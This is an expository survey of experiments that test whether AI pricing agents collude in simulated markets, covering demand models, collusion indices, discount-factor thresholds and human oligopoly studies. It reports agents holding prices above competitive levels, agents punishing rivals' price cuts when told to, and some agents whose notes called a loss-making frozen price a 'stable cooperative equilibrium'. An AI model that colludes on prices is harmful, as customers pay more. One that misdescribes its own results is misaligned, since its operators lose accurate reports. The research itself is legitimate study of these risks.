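# Designing simulated markets to test whether AI agents collude

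## What a simulated-market test measures

In a simulated-market test, AI agents run competing firms in an artificial market while a researcher records the prices they set. The market is a short computer program that collects a price from each agent, calculates how much each firm sells, and sends back the results so the agents can choose new prices. After many rounds, the researcher checks whether prices ended up higher than they would have been under competition.

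The experiment tests for collusion. In an oligopoly, a market with few enough sellers that each one's choice affects the others' profits, all the firms can earn more if all of them charge more. Collusion is explicit when firms agree on prices, quantities or market shares through messages, which competition law forbids. It is tacit when firms keep their prices up without communicating, because each expects its rivals to respond to a price cut. Harrington's *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2019) explains that American law mostly leaves tacit collusion alone because courts look for an agreement, and plaintiffs have almost never proved one without evidence that the firms communicated.

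Pricing software does not need to send messages to collude, and firms already use a lot of it. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 count in which more than a third of the vendors of best-selling Amazon items had automated their pricing. Outside observers can rarely tell whether such programs collude, because firms seldom disclose the software and nobody can observe what the price in the same market would have been under competition. In a simulated market, the researcher writes the demand function and so can calculate the competitive price exactly.

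### One period of a test

Later studies of language models have borrowed much of their design from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). In each period, the experimenters' program prompts the model separately for each firm. The prompt begins with the task, to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run", then gives the cost of making one unit and some text to discourage prices above a ceiling. It also includes a table of every firm's prices and the agent's own sales and profit over the last 100 periods. Language models keep no memory between calls, so the prompt also includes notes the same agent wrote in the previous period, under the headings "plans" and "insights". The model explains its reasoning, writes new notes and sets a price.

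After all the agents have set their prices, the program calculates sales and profits, adds a row to the table, and starts the next period. In this design, a session (one independent run of one market) lasts 300 periods, and the main results are averages over the last 50. The prompt omits the demand function and the fact that the competitor is a machine, and the agents can communicate only through their prices.

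*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a trimmed version with four firms and 200 periods. The history table covers 20 rounds, the plan and the insight are limited to 40 words each, and the prompt describes the number of rounds in the game as unknown. In Lee's sample note, the agent plans to keep its price at 2.10 and to follow immediately if a competitor goes below 2.00. The prompt doesn't mention undercutting or coordination, so if an agent starts to reason in those terms, it is drawing on the history table and whatever it learned in training.

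### Competing on price and competing on quantity

Both designs use price competition, which economists call Bertrand competition. Each firm sets a price and customers decide where to buy. If the products are identical, everyone buys from the cheapest seller. Whenever the price is above cost, a firm can take the whole market by cutting its price by a penny, so the only stable price is equal to cost, whether there are two sellers or twenty. This is the Nash price, at which no firm gains by changing its own price alone in a single round.

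In quantity competition, or Cournot competition, each firm decides how much to produce, and the market price falls until buyers take everything produced. Producing an extra unit lowers the price of everything the firm sells, so each firm stops expanding while the price is still above cost. The Nash outcome therefore lies between perfect competition and monopoly, even when the goods are identical, and moves towards perfect competition as more firms enter. In a quantity market, collusion shows up in the data as output below the Nash level.

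To simulate price competition in which the number of firms matters, a designer has to make the products differ slightly. Many AI pricing studies use the same demand function to do this.

### The logit market

Calvano and colleagues set up this market for Q-learning programs, which are simple algorithms that learn by trial and error which price pays best in which situation. Fish and colleagues carried it over to language models. With $n$ firms, the demand for firm $i$'s product is

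$$q_i = \frac{\exp\left(\frac{a_i - p_i}{\mu}\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\left(\frac{a_j - p_j}{\mu}\right) + \exp\left(\frac{a_0}{\mu}\right)}$$

and its profit for the period is

$$\pi_i = (p_i - c)\,q_i.$$

Here $p_i$ is the firm's price, $a_i$ is the quality of its product and $c$ is the cost of one unit. One can read $q_i$ as the share of customers who buy from firm $i$. The last term in the denominator represents customers who buy nothing, and $a_0$ sets how attractive that option is. $\mu$ measures how different the products seem to customers. As $\mu$ approaches zero, the products become perfect substitutes and the Nash price falls towards cost. The usual values are $a_i = 2$, $c = 1$, $\mu = 0.25$ and $a_0 = 0$.

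The benchmarks follow from a little calculus. A firm that raises its price earns more on each sale but loses customers, some to rivals and some to the option of buying nothing. Its profit is highest when

$$p_i - c = \frac{\mu}{1 - q_i},$$

and the Nash price is the one at which this holds for every firm at once. Now suppose that a single owner runs all the firms. A customer who switches from one of its products to another is no loss, so the owner worries only about people who leave the market altogether, and the condition becomes

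$$p - c = \frac{\mu}{1 - nq}.$$

The monopoly price maximises the firms' joint profit. When two firms charge the Nash price, each serves about 47 per cent of customers, so the markup is 0.25/0.53, or about 0.47. Under a single owner, about 27 per cent of customers buy nothing, and the markup is 0.25/0.27, or about 0.93.

| Firms | Nash price | Monopoly price | Nash profit per firm | Monopoly profit per firm |
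|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Adding firms widens the gap between the two benchmarks. Four firms compete harder than two, and they also have more to gain from colluding. Their monopoly profit is about two and a half times their Nash profit, compared with one and a half times in the duopoly. Each firm also has a large incentive to undercut the others, and in a single round nothing deters it. Lee calculates that if three firms hold the monopoly price and the fourth cuts its price to 1.50, the fourth raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and reduces each of the others' profits to 0.08.

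Economists call any price above the Nash price supracompetitive, whatever caused it.

### Turning prices into a score

A price of 1.70 means little to someone who does not know the market, so researchers put their results on a scale. The profit index of Calvano and colleagues is

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi^N$ the profit at the Nash price and $\pi^M$ the profit at the monopoly price. Zero is Nash profit and 1 is monopoly profit. The price index applies the same scale to prices. For four firms that all charge the same price, the formulas give the following:

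| Common price | Profit per firm | Profit index | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.037 | −0.37 | −0.25 |
| 1.33 | 0.082 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 0.163 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 2.05 | 0.201 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.00 | 0.034 | −0.40 | 2.31 |

The profit index is negative when prices are very low and when they are very high. Firms that all charge 1.15 sell plenty but earn very little on each sale, while firms that all charge 3.00 lose nearly all their customers. Someone who saw only the index values, −0.37 and −0.40, would take both for fierce competition. In this market, the index falls below zero once the common price passes about 2.71.

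Lee ran 20 markets in which GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, operated all four firms. The average price was 2.62, far above the monopoly price, and the average profit index was −0.15. Fourteen markets had drifted well above the monopoly price, so their customers paid more than a cartel would have charged. Two had slid below cost, and the other four earned close to monopoly profit. The average profit index therefore combines opposite failures, pricing too high and pricing too low. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) reports a more extreme case from the two-firm market, where Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, had a price index of 13.1 and a profit index of −1.69 before any training in the game.

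Negative scores are also hard to compare across markets. If prices rise so high that nobody buys, profit is zero, which gives a score of −0.68 with four firms but about −1.95 with two.

The two indices also differ in the normal range. At 1.70, prices are halfway to the monopoly level, but firms already earn two thirds of the extra profit because the profit curve flattens near its peak. The profit index can therefore be high while prices are still somewhat below the monopoly level.

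Two more distortions come from the set-up. Q-learning programs need a short list of possible prices, and the 15 prices in the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues did not include the exact Nash price. Firms at the nearest price above it would score about 0.12 without any collusion. Language models can name any price, but their choices may depend on the currency unit. Multiplying every price and cost by ten does not change the economics, so it should not change the index. Fish and colleagues varied the unit because they saw no reason to expect that it would have no effect on language models, and Tran and Yu found that the untrained Qwen3-0.6B's price index fell from 13.1 to 5.1 when they multiplied prices by ten. Such a score probably reflects the numerals in the prompt more than any strategy.

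Lee addresses the two-sided zero by reporting both indices and sorting every session into a category (near monopoly, partial collusion, near Nash, over-priced, below cost), so that readers can see the mix of outcomes behind an average. This approach takes little extra work and seems right.

### Where zero sits

Both indices are zero at the Nash equilibrium. Much of the older research with human subjects sets zero at a different benchmark, which can turn a positive score into a negative one.

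In 1963 Fouraker and Siegel published one of the earliest sets of oligopoly experiments. They put students in separate cubicles, assigned them at random to markets of two or three sellers, and gave them tables showing how profits depended on everyone's choices. In one treatment three sellers competed on quantity, and each learned its own profit and the industry's total profit. The predicted total output was 60 under perfect competition, 45 in Nash equilibrium, and 30 under a cartel. Eleven groups averaged 48.1 in the next-to-last round.

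Engel (2015), in *Tacit Collusion*, uses this result to explain the scale in his survey of 140 laboratory studies. He measures collusion from perfect competition, which gives (60 − 48.1)/(60 − 30), or about 40 per cent. Measured from the Nash prediction, the same students score (45 − 48.1)/(45 − 30), or about −21 per cent, because they produced less than a perfectly competitive market would but more than Nash predicts.

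Engel made his choice because he writes for competition authorities. When firms play Nash in an oligopoly, customers usually still pay more than cost and some worthwhile sales do not happen, so an authority concerned with harm should measure from the point where there is none. He regards Nash as the more useful benchmark for diagnosis, and he had used it in an earlier survey. Nash is the better zero point for most AI studies, because they test whether agents did something that self-interested firms in a single round would not. It remains a single-round benchmark even though the agents play hundreds of rounds. Engel notes that this is standard practice, since a repeated game usually has too many equilibria to yield one prediction.

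The index used in AI studies is zero at the Nash price, whereas Engel's scale for human experiments is zero at perfect competition, which in the logit market means a price of 1. Firms that price exactly at Nash in that market therefore score zero on the AI index, but on Engel's scale two such firms would score about 51 per cent and four would score about 31 per cent. The two scales agree only where Nash and perfect competition coincide, as they do for price competition with identical products. In any other market, one set of scores has to be recalculated before AI and human results can be compared.

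### Two meanings of "collusion"

An index locates an outcome. Whether a high outcome amounts to collusion depends on the definition, and researchers use two.

One definition of collusion is based on the outcome. Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn use "algorithmic collusion" for any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without a human having designed them to do so. They deliberately keep the definition broad because they think a precise one would be premature. Fish and colleagues quote and follow them. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) likewise applies the term to learning algorithms that end up setting prices above the Nash equilibrium level.

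The other definition is based on how the firms behave. Harrington, a co-author of the broad definition, gave this much narrower one in his own earlier article, where firms collude when they follow strategies that reward a rival for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing from it. Such strategies produce high prices, but other things can too. His example is a firm or group of firms that lobbies the government for a legal minimum price, which makes customers pay more without any collusion.

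The broad definition and Harrington's can classify the same experimental result differently. Calvano and colleagues discuss an early study by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, whose Q-learning programs competed on quantity and held output below the Nash level. Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion, but output fell even further when the programs were short-sighted and had no memory of past actions. Such programs cannot punish a rival for what it did earlier, and they have no reason to fear future punishment themselves. Calvano and colleagues suspect that the programs had failed to learn how to maximise profit. That would still count as algorithmic collusion under the broad definition, but under Harrington's it would be a mistake that benefited the sellers.

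Calvano and colleagues think the difference between colluding and optimising badly matters even if the customer pays the same either way, because a firm would soon drop a program that optimises badly but keep one that colludes well. However, a real firm does not know what it would earn at the Nash price, so it might not be able to tell which kind it has. Some of Lee's agents would have given it no warning. In four of the 20 markets that Google's Gemini ran alone, prices froze at 3.00 and profits fell to less than half the Nash level, yet the agents described a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes. Tran and Yu give a stronger reason: breaking an enforced cartel requires a different remedy from correcting agents that have misread their market.

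None of the scores can show which of these has happened. A profit index of 0.8 meets the broad definition of collusion, but it doesn't establish whether Harrington's is met, because his depends on what rivals would have done if one firm had cut its price. Testing that requires forcing a price cut and observing the response. Lee uses the broad sense when writing that collusion is a property of the model. Lee's own data are doubtful evidence of collusion in Harrington's narrower sense. The Gemini and Claude agents had the highest scores when each model ran a market alone, but after the first 30 periods they answered a new undercut with a price cut of their own only about one time in five.

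### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

It is also unclear whether a high score shows that a model is able to collude or that it is inclined to. *Capability* is the usual word for what a system can do, and *propensity*, in the informal definition of *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), is what it tends to do. For collusion, capability means that agents can hold prices up when told to, and propensity means how readily they do it under ordinary instructions. Most market tests are meant to measure propensity.

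Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that tests of propensity often confuse it with capability when the tasks vary in difficulty. They avoid this by keeping the tasks easy. In one of their examples, a system that may have a favourite colour must pick the pot with more money in it. The red pot holds $100 and the blue pot holds $101, or $200 in another version. Comparing the sums takes no skill, so a system that picks red shows a preference for red, and the amount it passes up in the blue pot shows how strong that preference is.

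A pricing game is hard because the agent has to find a good price without knowing the demand function. A low profit index may therefore mean that the agents competed or that they couldn't find a good price. Lee's GPT agents seem to have had the second problem, since their plans contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay near their rivals. To screen for this problem, Fish and colleagues first tested candidate models in a market with no competitors, then ran the main experiment with the model that priced best there. This step is worth copying, because if a model can't price sensibly on its own, its behavior in a market with competitors reveals little about its inclinations.

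Instructing agents to punish price cuts tests whether they are able to. Tran and Yu told agents running on Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, to hold the monopoly price and respond to any price cut by charging the Nash price for a period, and the agents did so. Agents on the same model barely reacted to a rival's cut when the prompt did not mention punishment, so the model can punish but tends not to unless told to.

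The propensity to collude also depends on the wording of the prompt. Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions in December 2023 and January 2024, using the now-obsolete GPT-4. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other invited riskier experiments and added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices were clearly higher under the first. Agents given that prompt consistently answered, when asked, that a lower price sells more, so missing knowledge does not explain the gap. Lee concludes that the propensity to collude is a fixed characteristic of the model, but tested only one prompt, with reasoning at its lowest setting. Those results support the narrower claim that models differ widely when given the same instructions.

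## Theory: when collusion can last

A market test can reveal an inclination to collude only if collusion would be profitable in that market. In the two-firm logit market, firms that both charge the monopoly price of 1.93 earn about 0.338 each per period. If one firm drops its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.93, it serves 62 per cent of customers instead of 36 per cent and earns 0.412. Undercutting is therefore profitable unless it reduces the firm's later profits enough to offset the gain.

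### The critical discount factor

Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971) described a way for firms to impose that cost without a contract. Every firm charges the high price for as long as all the others do. Once any firm cheats, they all charge the Nash price forever. Economists call this strategy a grim trigger. The threat is credible because no firm can gain by changing its price while the others charge the Nash price.

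Whether the threat deters anyone depends on how much the firms care about the future. The discount factor, $\delta$, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. A firm that never cheats earns the monopoly profit $\pi^M$ every period, which is worth $\pi^M/(1-\delta)$ in total. A cheater earns $\pi^D$ once, the most it can make by undercutting rivals who charge the monopoly price, and the Nash profit $\pi^N$ in every later period. Staying honest is at least as good if

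$$\frac{\pi^M}{1-\delta} \ge \pi^D + \frac{\delta\,\pi^N}{1-\delta},$$

which rearranges to

$$\delta \ge \delta^* = \frac{\pi^D - \pi^M}{\pi^D - \pi^N}.$$

With two firms, the threshold is (0.412 − 0.338)/(0.412 − 0.223), or about 0.39. A cheater gains 0.074 once and then loses 0.115 in every later period, so even fairly impatient firms can hold the monopoly price. With four firms, a cheater takes customers from three rivals instead of one. It gains 0.154 once and then loses 0.120 per period, which raises the threshold to 0.56.

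| Firms | Nash profit | Monopoly profit | Best deviation profit | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.223 | 0.338 | 0.412 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.120 | 0.250 | 0.374 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.082 | 0.201 | 0.355 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.098 | 0.314 | 0.75 |

Simulations with learning algorithms usually use a discount factor of 0.95, which is above every threshold in the table. Collusion is still profitable at that discount factor, so if prices fall as a designer adds firms, the firms may be finding it harder to settle on a price.

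These thresholds are for the full monopoly price. Firms need less patience to hold a lower price because they gain less by undercutting it. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a market with linear demand. In the two-firm logit market, firms can hold a price of 1.70, about halfway between Nash and monopoly, with a discount factor of 0.17. With a discount factor of 0.30, which is too low for the monopoly price, they can hold about 1.84. The threshold falls towards zero as the target approaches the Nash price, so firms that care about the future at all could keep prices slightly above Nash.

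The calculation must use the cheater's best price. Keppo and colleagues allow a cheater only the Nash price, which simplifies the algebra but understates the gain from cheating. In the two-firm logit market, the Nash price of 1.47 is lower than a cheater would choose, and using it would put the threshold at 0.21 instead of 0.39.

### The Friedman index

Experimental economists often express the same trade-off as a ratio, the gain from collusion divided by the gain from cheating:

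$$F = \frac{\pi^M - \pi^N}{\pi^D - \pi^M}.$$

The denominator of the threshold, $\pi^D - \pi^N$, is the sum of these two gains. Dividing the top and bottom of the threshold by $\pi^D - \pi^M$ therefore gives

$$\delta^* = \frac{1}{1+F}.$$

The index is 1.54 for the two-firm logit market and 0.78 for the four-firm one. *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* (Fiala and Suetens, 2017) reports the index for 46 treatments from laboratory oligopolies with at least three sellers. It averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.13 to 3, which corresponds to thresholds from 0.88 down to 0.25. Firms in the four-firm logit market are therefore about as tempted to cheat as those in a typical laboratory market, while the two-firm market is considerably more favorable to collusion.

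The index also shows how long a punishment has to last. Suppose the firms charge the Nash price for one period after a cheat and then return to the monopoly price. The cheater loses $\pi^M - \pi^N$ only once, so the threshold becomes $1/F$. That is 0.65 for two firms. For four firms it is 1.29, which no discount factor can reach, because cheating brings in 0.154 and one period of punishment costs only 0.120. Four firms need at least two periods of punishment, and with two periods the discount factor must be at least 0.74. An agent in a four-firm market might therefore punish every price cut with one period at the Nash price without deterring cheating.

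*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports two discount-factor thresholds for an experiment in which people could let a trained Q-learning program set their prices. Permanent punishment at a price of zero can sustain the monopoly price if the discount factor is at least one third. The program punishes for only one period, at a price of one, so sustaining the monopoly price requires a discount factor of at least two thirds.

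### Known and unknown endings

All of this assumes that the market has no known last period. Suppose instead that every firm knows the market will close after period 300. In period 300 the firms have no future profits to protect, so they all charge the Nash price. Nothing that happens in period 299 can change that, so they charge the Nash price in period 299 too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to period 1. In a market with a single Nash equilibrium, this argument, called backward induction, rules out collusion in every period, however patient the firms are.

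Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, discuss two ways in which the argument can fail. If a single round has several Nash equilibria, firms can end on a more profitable one if nobody has cheated and a less profitable one otherwise. The market of Normann and colleagues has this property. Two firms sell identical goods at whole-number prices to 60 customers who will pay up to 4, and a shared price of 0, 1 or 2 is a Nash equilibrium. Their experiment ended at random, but with a known ending the firms could charge 4 until the last two periods, then 2 if nobody had cheated and 0 otherwise. A firm that undercut to 3 would gain 60 in that period but lose 120 over the last two. The logit market has only one Nash equilibrium price when firms can choose any price, but it can have more when they must choose from a coarse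 list.

Backward induction can also fail when firms are unsure what kind of rival they face. If there is a small chance that the rival will punish cheating even at its own expense, a firm may prefer to keep colluding until near the end. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that, in a long enough game, even a tiny probability of such irrationality can support almost any outcome that an endless game would. Which outcome it supports depends on the kind of irrationality assumed. A language model that doesn't know what is setting its rival's price is in a similar position, so collusion may still be rational for it even if the last period is announced.

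A random ending is easy to analyse. If each period is followed by another with probability $\delta$, profit that lies $t$ periods ahead arrives with probability $\delta^t$, so the chance of continuing acts as a discount factor. Normann and colleagues told their participants that each round had a 95 per cent chance of being followed by another. If an agent also discounts future profit, its own discount factor is multiplied by the chance of continuing. With no such extra discounting, the two-firm threshold of 0.39 corresponds to a market expected to last only about 1.6 periods in total.

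Tests with language models often don't specify a discount factor, so nobody can calculate whether the agents were patient enough to collude. The "unknown number of rounds" in Lee's prompt could mean three or three thousand. Tran and Yu trained their forward-looking agents with discount factors of 0.9 to 0.95 but asked their prompted agents only to maximise total profit, and they acknowledge that this instruction contains no discount factor.

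One remedy is to write the discount factor into the prompt. Keppo and colleagues did this with a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model in the two-firm logit market, with ten runs per condition. Pairs given a discount factor of 0.95 settled at an average price of 1.80, and pairs given 0 settled at the Nash price of 1.47. When one agent was given 0.95 and the other 0, the price averaged 1.62. Keppo and colleagues count this drop as support for their theoretical model, but that model has no collusive equilibrium for such a pair, because an agent that places no value on future profits gains from cheating whatever its rival threatens. The instruction clearly moves prices in the direction the theory predicts, but because the mixed pairs stayed above the Nash price, it is doubtful that the agents were weighing threats as the theory describes.

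### Why the theory does not predict a price

Firms that meet the condition can collude but need not, because charging the Nash price in every period is also an equilibrium, however patient they are. Friedman's argument applies to any outcome that gives every firm more than its Nash profit, so at a discount factor of 0.95 firms can sustain any common price from Nash to monopoly, as well as many unequal splits.

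The folk theorem widens the range further. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that patient enough players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than its minimax payoff, if there are two players or if the game meets a technical condition on its possible payoffs. In their two-player proof, after a deviation each player holds the other to at most its minimax payoff for a fixed number of periods, and the punishment restarts if either player fails to carry it out. Such punishments can be harsher than a return to Nash, so they can deter cheating that a grim trigger would not.

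In Lee's market, firms may charge as little as zero, so three of them can hold the fourth's profit to almost nothing. In four of Lee's Gemini markets, the price stopped changing at 3.00, which left profits below the Nash level. Because such harsh punishment is possible, even that price is an equilibrium outcome if firms are patient enough. A shared mistake is a far more plausible explanation than an elaborate threat, but the price alone doesn't contradict the theory. The theory can fix the two ends of the profit index and the patience that collusion requires, but data are needed to show where agents land between those ends.

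### When firms cannot see a price cut

A grim trigger also requires the firms to notice cheating. Keppo and colleagues work out what happens if a rival detects a cheat only with probability $\rho$ and never raises a false alarm. In terms of the Friedman index, their threshold is

$$\delta^* = \frac{1}{1+\rho F}.$$

In the two-firm logit market, halving the chance of detection raises the minimum discount factor that sustains collusion from 0.39 to 0.56. With four firms and a one-in-twenty chance of detection, the minimum is 0.96, so the usual discount factor of 0.95 is too low.

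*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that choose quantities and see the market price but not one another's output. The central problem is false alarms. Demand fluctuates, so a low price may mean that a firm overproduced or that customers bought less. The firms settle on a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, they all produce their Nash quantities for a fixed number of periods and then resume restricting output.

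Price wars now break out even though nobody has cheated. Each firm can work out that its rivals had no reason to cheat and that weak demand must be to blame. It still has to join the price war, because if firms ignored low prices, overproducing would become profitable and collusion would collapse. Firms may also have to accept less than the monopoly profit in normal times, because a less ambitious target requires fewer and shorter price wars. In an example that Green and Porter base roughly on estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s, prices fall low enough to trigger a price war in 2.5 per cent of normal weeks, and each price war lasts ten weeks. The cartel then spends about a fifth of its time at competitive output, even though no firm cheats.

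In a simulated market with random demand, a sudden fall in prices does not prove that collusion has failed. If a score averages the last 50 periods, most of those periods could fall within a price war. More noise makes it harder to punish only those who cheat. Tran and Yu also ran a simulated asset market in which agents see total orders, including random ones, but not each other's individual orders. When two traders restrict their orders as a cartel would and one cheats, the cheating shifts the total by only about a quarter of the noise's standard deviation for each unit of the asset's value. Agents told to punish based only on total orders raised false alarms and showed no clear response to real cheating.

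The standard logit market has no such noise, and the history table usually lists every price. Even if the table omits rivals' prices, agents can detect a price cut from their own sales. In the two-firm market, if one firm lowers its price from 1.93 to 1.66, the other's share falls from 36 to 22 per cent. A designer who wants to make punishment impossible has to withhold each firm's own sales as well as its rivals' prices.

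*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) included some markets where a Q-learning module set prices without any signal of what the rival had done. Keeping the same two agents together still led to higher prices than regularly reshuffling them. Punishment cannot explain that result, because the module could not react to a rival's price cut.

### Choosing a market and reporting it

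Every test should report the threshold for each market it uses, next to the discount factor or continuation probability that the agents were given. Designers can calculate the threshold from three profits before running any sessions. Tran and Yu do this for their asset market, where the thresholds are 0.529 with two traders and 0.571 with three. The report should also state what the agents know about when the game will end and what they can observe, since either can make collusion unprofitable even when the basic threshold is low.

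Any competent profit-maximiser told to ignore the future would charge the Nash price, so agents that do so give no evidence of a competitive disposition. The same is true of agents that know which period is the last and have no doubts about their rivals. If the discount factor is positive but below the threshold, the fair benchmark is the highest price the firms could have sustained, such as 1.84 for two firms with a discount factor of 0.30.

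Markets where collusion cannot be profitable are still useful as placebo conditions. If prices stay high there, something other than a profitable cartel is keeping them high, and it may also be inflating the scores in the main experiment.

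## Human experiments on the number of firms and the form of competition

When people play the firms in market experiments, prices usually fall as the number of firms increases, even though in theory two firms or ten can sustain the monopoly price if they are patient enough. Economists disagree about why prices fall.

### From two firms to five

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*, put 84 people into quantity-setting markets with a linear demand curve. There were six markets of each size, from two to five firms, and each ran for 25 periods with the same people. The second column of the table gives their result, output late in the session divided by Nash output. The other columns convert this ratio to the two scales for collusion, given that a cartel in such a market would produce half the perfectly competitive output and $n$ firms at Nash would produce $n/(n+1)$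 of it.

| Firms | Output relative to Nash | Collusion, measured from Nash | Collusion, measured from perfect competition | Exact Nash play, measured from perfect competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.02 | −0.05 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.07 | −0.18 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

Only the duopolies held output clearly below the Nash level. Three firms produced roughly the Nash quantity, and four or five produced more. But the sample was small, with six markets of each size. Horstmann (2016) reanalysed the data in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries* and found a statistically significant difference between two firms and three, but not between three and four.

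Engel had far more data, with 657 treatments from 140 papers. A treatment is one version of an experiment, such as a three-firm market with full information, and he gives more weight to treatments with more independent groups. On his scale, which starts at perfect competition, duopolies average about 56 per cent. Markets with three firms score 12 points lower than duopolies, and markets with four score 26 points lower. Beyond four firms the averages are irregular, because large markets are expensive to run and few experimenters have run them. Markets with five firms, for instance, score only 12 points below duopolies.

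Treatments from the same paper share a laboratory, a pool of students and other unrecorded features, so the 657 treatments may not be independent evidence. Engel therefore calculates every effect twice, the second time with standard errors clustered by paper to allow for correlation within each one. Clustering is more cautious, but the best evidence often comes from a single paper whose experimenters changed one feature and left the rest alone, and clustering treats that variation as noise. Engel thinks neither choice is simply right. With clustering, the four-firm effect remains statistically significant but the three-firm effect does not. If he instead fits a straight line through all market sizes, collusion falls by 6.6 points per extra firm, and this trend also remains significant with clustering.

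The last column of the table suggests a further reason for care. In a linear quantity market, people who play exactly Nash lose 17 points on Engel's scale when a third firm joins and 27 when there are four. His estimates of 12 and 26 points are about what one would see if nobody in such markets colluded at all. That can't be the whole explanation, because his sample also includes price competition between identical products, where Nash and perfect competition nearly coincide at every market size. Collusion falls there as well. Horstmann calculates that in the price experiment of Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, two firms that could not talk got 50 per cent of the way to the monopoly price and four got 6 per cent. (Talking raised profits at every market size.)

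### Three firms or four

Many disputed mergers would take a market from four firms to three, so competition authorities care a good deal about whether the fourth firm matters. Horstmann tested this in an experiment where students sold differentiated products for 60 periods, setting prices in some markets and quantities in others. Almost every condition had 12 markets. The averages on the price index that starts at Nash were as follows.

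| Firms | Setting prices | Setting quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

The averages fall at every step, yet the thesis concludes that three and four firms are equally competitive when Nash is the benchmark. The estimated drop from three firms to four was 14 points with a standard error of 9.5, so the data were compatible with a fall of up to about 33 points or a rise of up to about 5. Horstmann warns that an insignificant difference does not prove that there is no difference. The drop was significant when perfect competition was the benchmark.

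*Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018), the journal version of this research, reports the opposite result, that collusion falls with each added firm, from two to three to four. The result holds with symmetric and asymmetric firms, and under both price and quantity competition. The experiments had 368 participants, compared with 296 in the thesis. The later conclusion seems more likely to be right, since the averages in the thesis already pointed that way. It also means that an AI study with a dozen sessions per market size could easily miss the difference between three agents and four.

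### Head count or temptation

Adding a firm to a market also makes cheating more tempting. The size of this effect depends on the form of competition, as the discount-factor thresholds under a grim trigger show.

| Firms | Quantities, identical products | Prices, identical products | Prices, logit market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

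The threshold rises fastest when firms compete on price with identical products, because a firm that cheats then goes from $1/n$ of the market to all of it. So people in larger markets might collude less because it is hard to coordinate with several others, or because each has more to gain by cheating.

Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, separated these explanations with 360 participants in 20-round quantity markets. Firm $i$ received the price

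$$p_i = 81 - q_i - \theta \sum_{j \ne i} q_j,$$

where $q_i$ is its own output and $\theta$ is how strongly each rival's output pushes its price down. In the standard version $\theta$ is 1 whatever the number of firms. In the other version, which they call normalised, $\theta$ is 3 with one rival, 1.5 with two and 1 with three. One rival thus has the effect of three, and a seller has the same profit table at every market size. The cartel output is always 10 per firm, the Nash output 16 and the perfectly competitive output 20. The Friedman index, the gain from colluding divided by the gain from cheating, is always 0.64.

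In the standard markets, output followed the usual pattern, rising from 1.02 times the Nash level with two firms to 1.30 times with four. In the normalised markets, it was 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 times the Nash level with two, three and four firms. On the index that starts at Nash, the estimated difference between two firms and four was 0.05, and the data rule out a drop of more than about 0.15. Hanaki and Masiliūnas conclude that the number of firms has no direct effect on average output, and that the number effect comes from changes in incentives or in which numbers catch people's attention.

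I would not go quite that far on this evidence, a cautious reader might reply, because there was hardly any collusion to lose.

Even the two-firm normalised markets scored only 0.05, almost the Nash level, whereas Horstmann's duopolies scored 0.63 and 0.83. If two firms never start colluding, there is no collusion for a third and fourth firm to disrupt. The experiment therefore leaves open whether larger groups find it harder to keep colluding once they have started.

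The range of permitted choices may also have contributed to the pattern in the standard markets. Participants could produce anything from 0 to 50, and with four firms the Nash output of 16 is near the bottom of that range, so mistakes tend to be above it. Hanaki and Masiliūnas calculated that players who favour better-paying choices but make mistakes would produce on average 1.00 times the Nash output with two firms and 1.29 times with four, almost exactly what participants produced. They used an error rate close to the one that best fits their data, so the match is not an independent prediction. Still, the calculation shows that mistakes alone could produce a number effect of this size.

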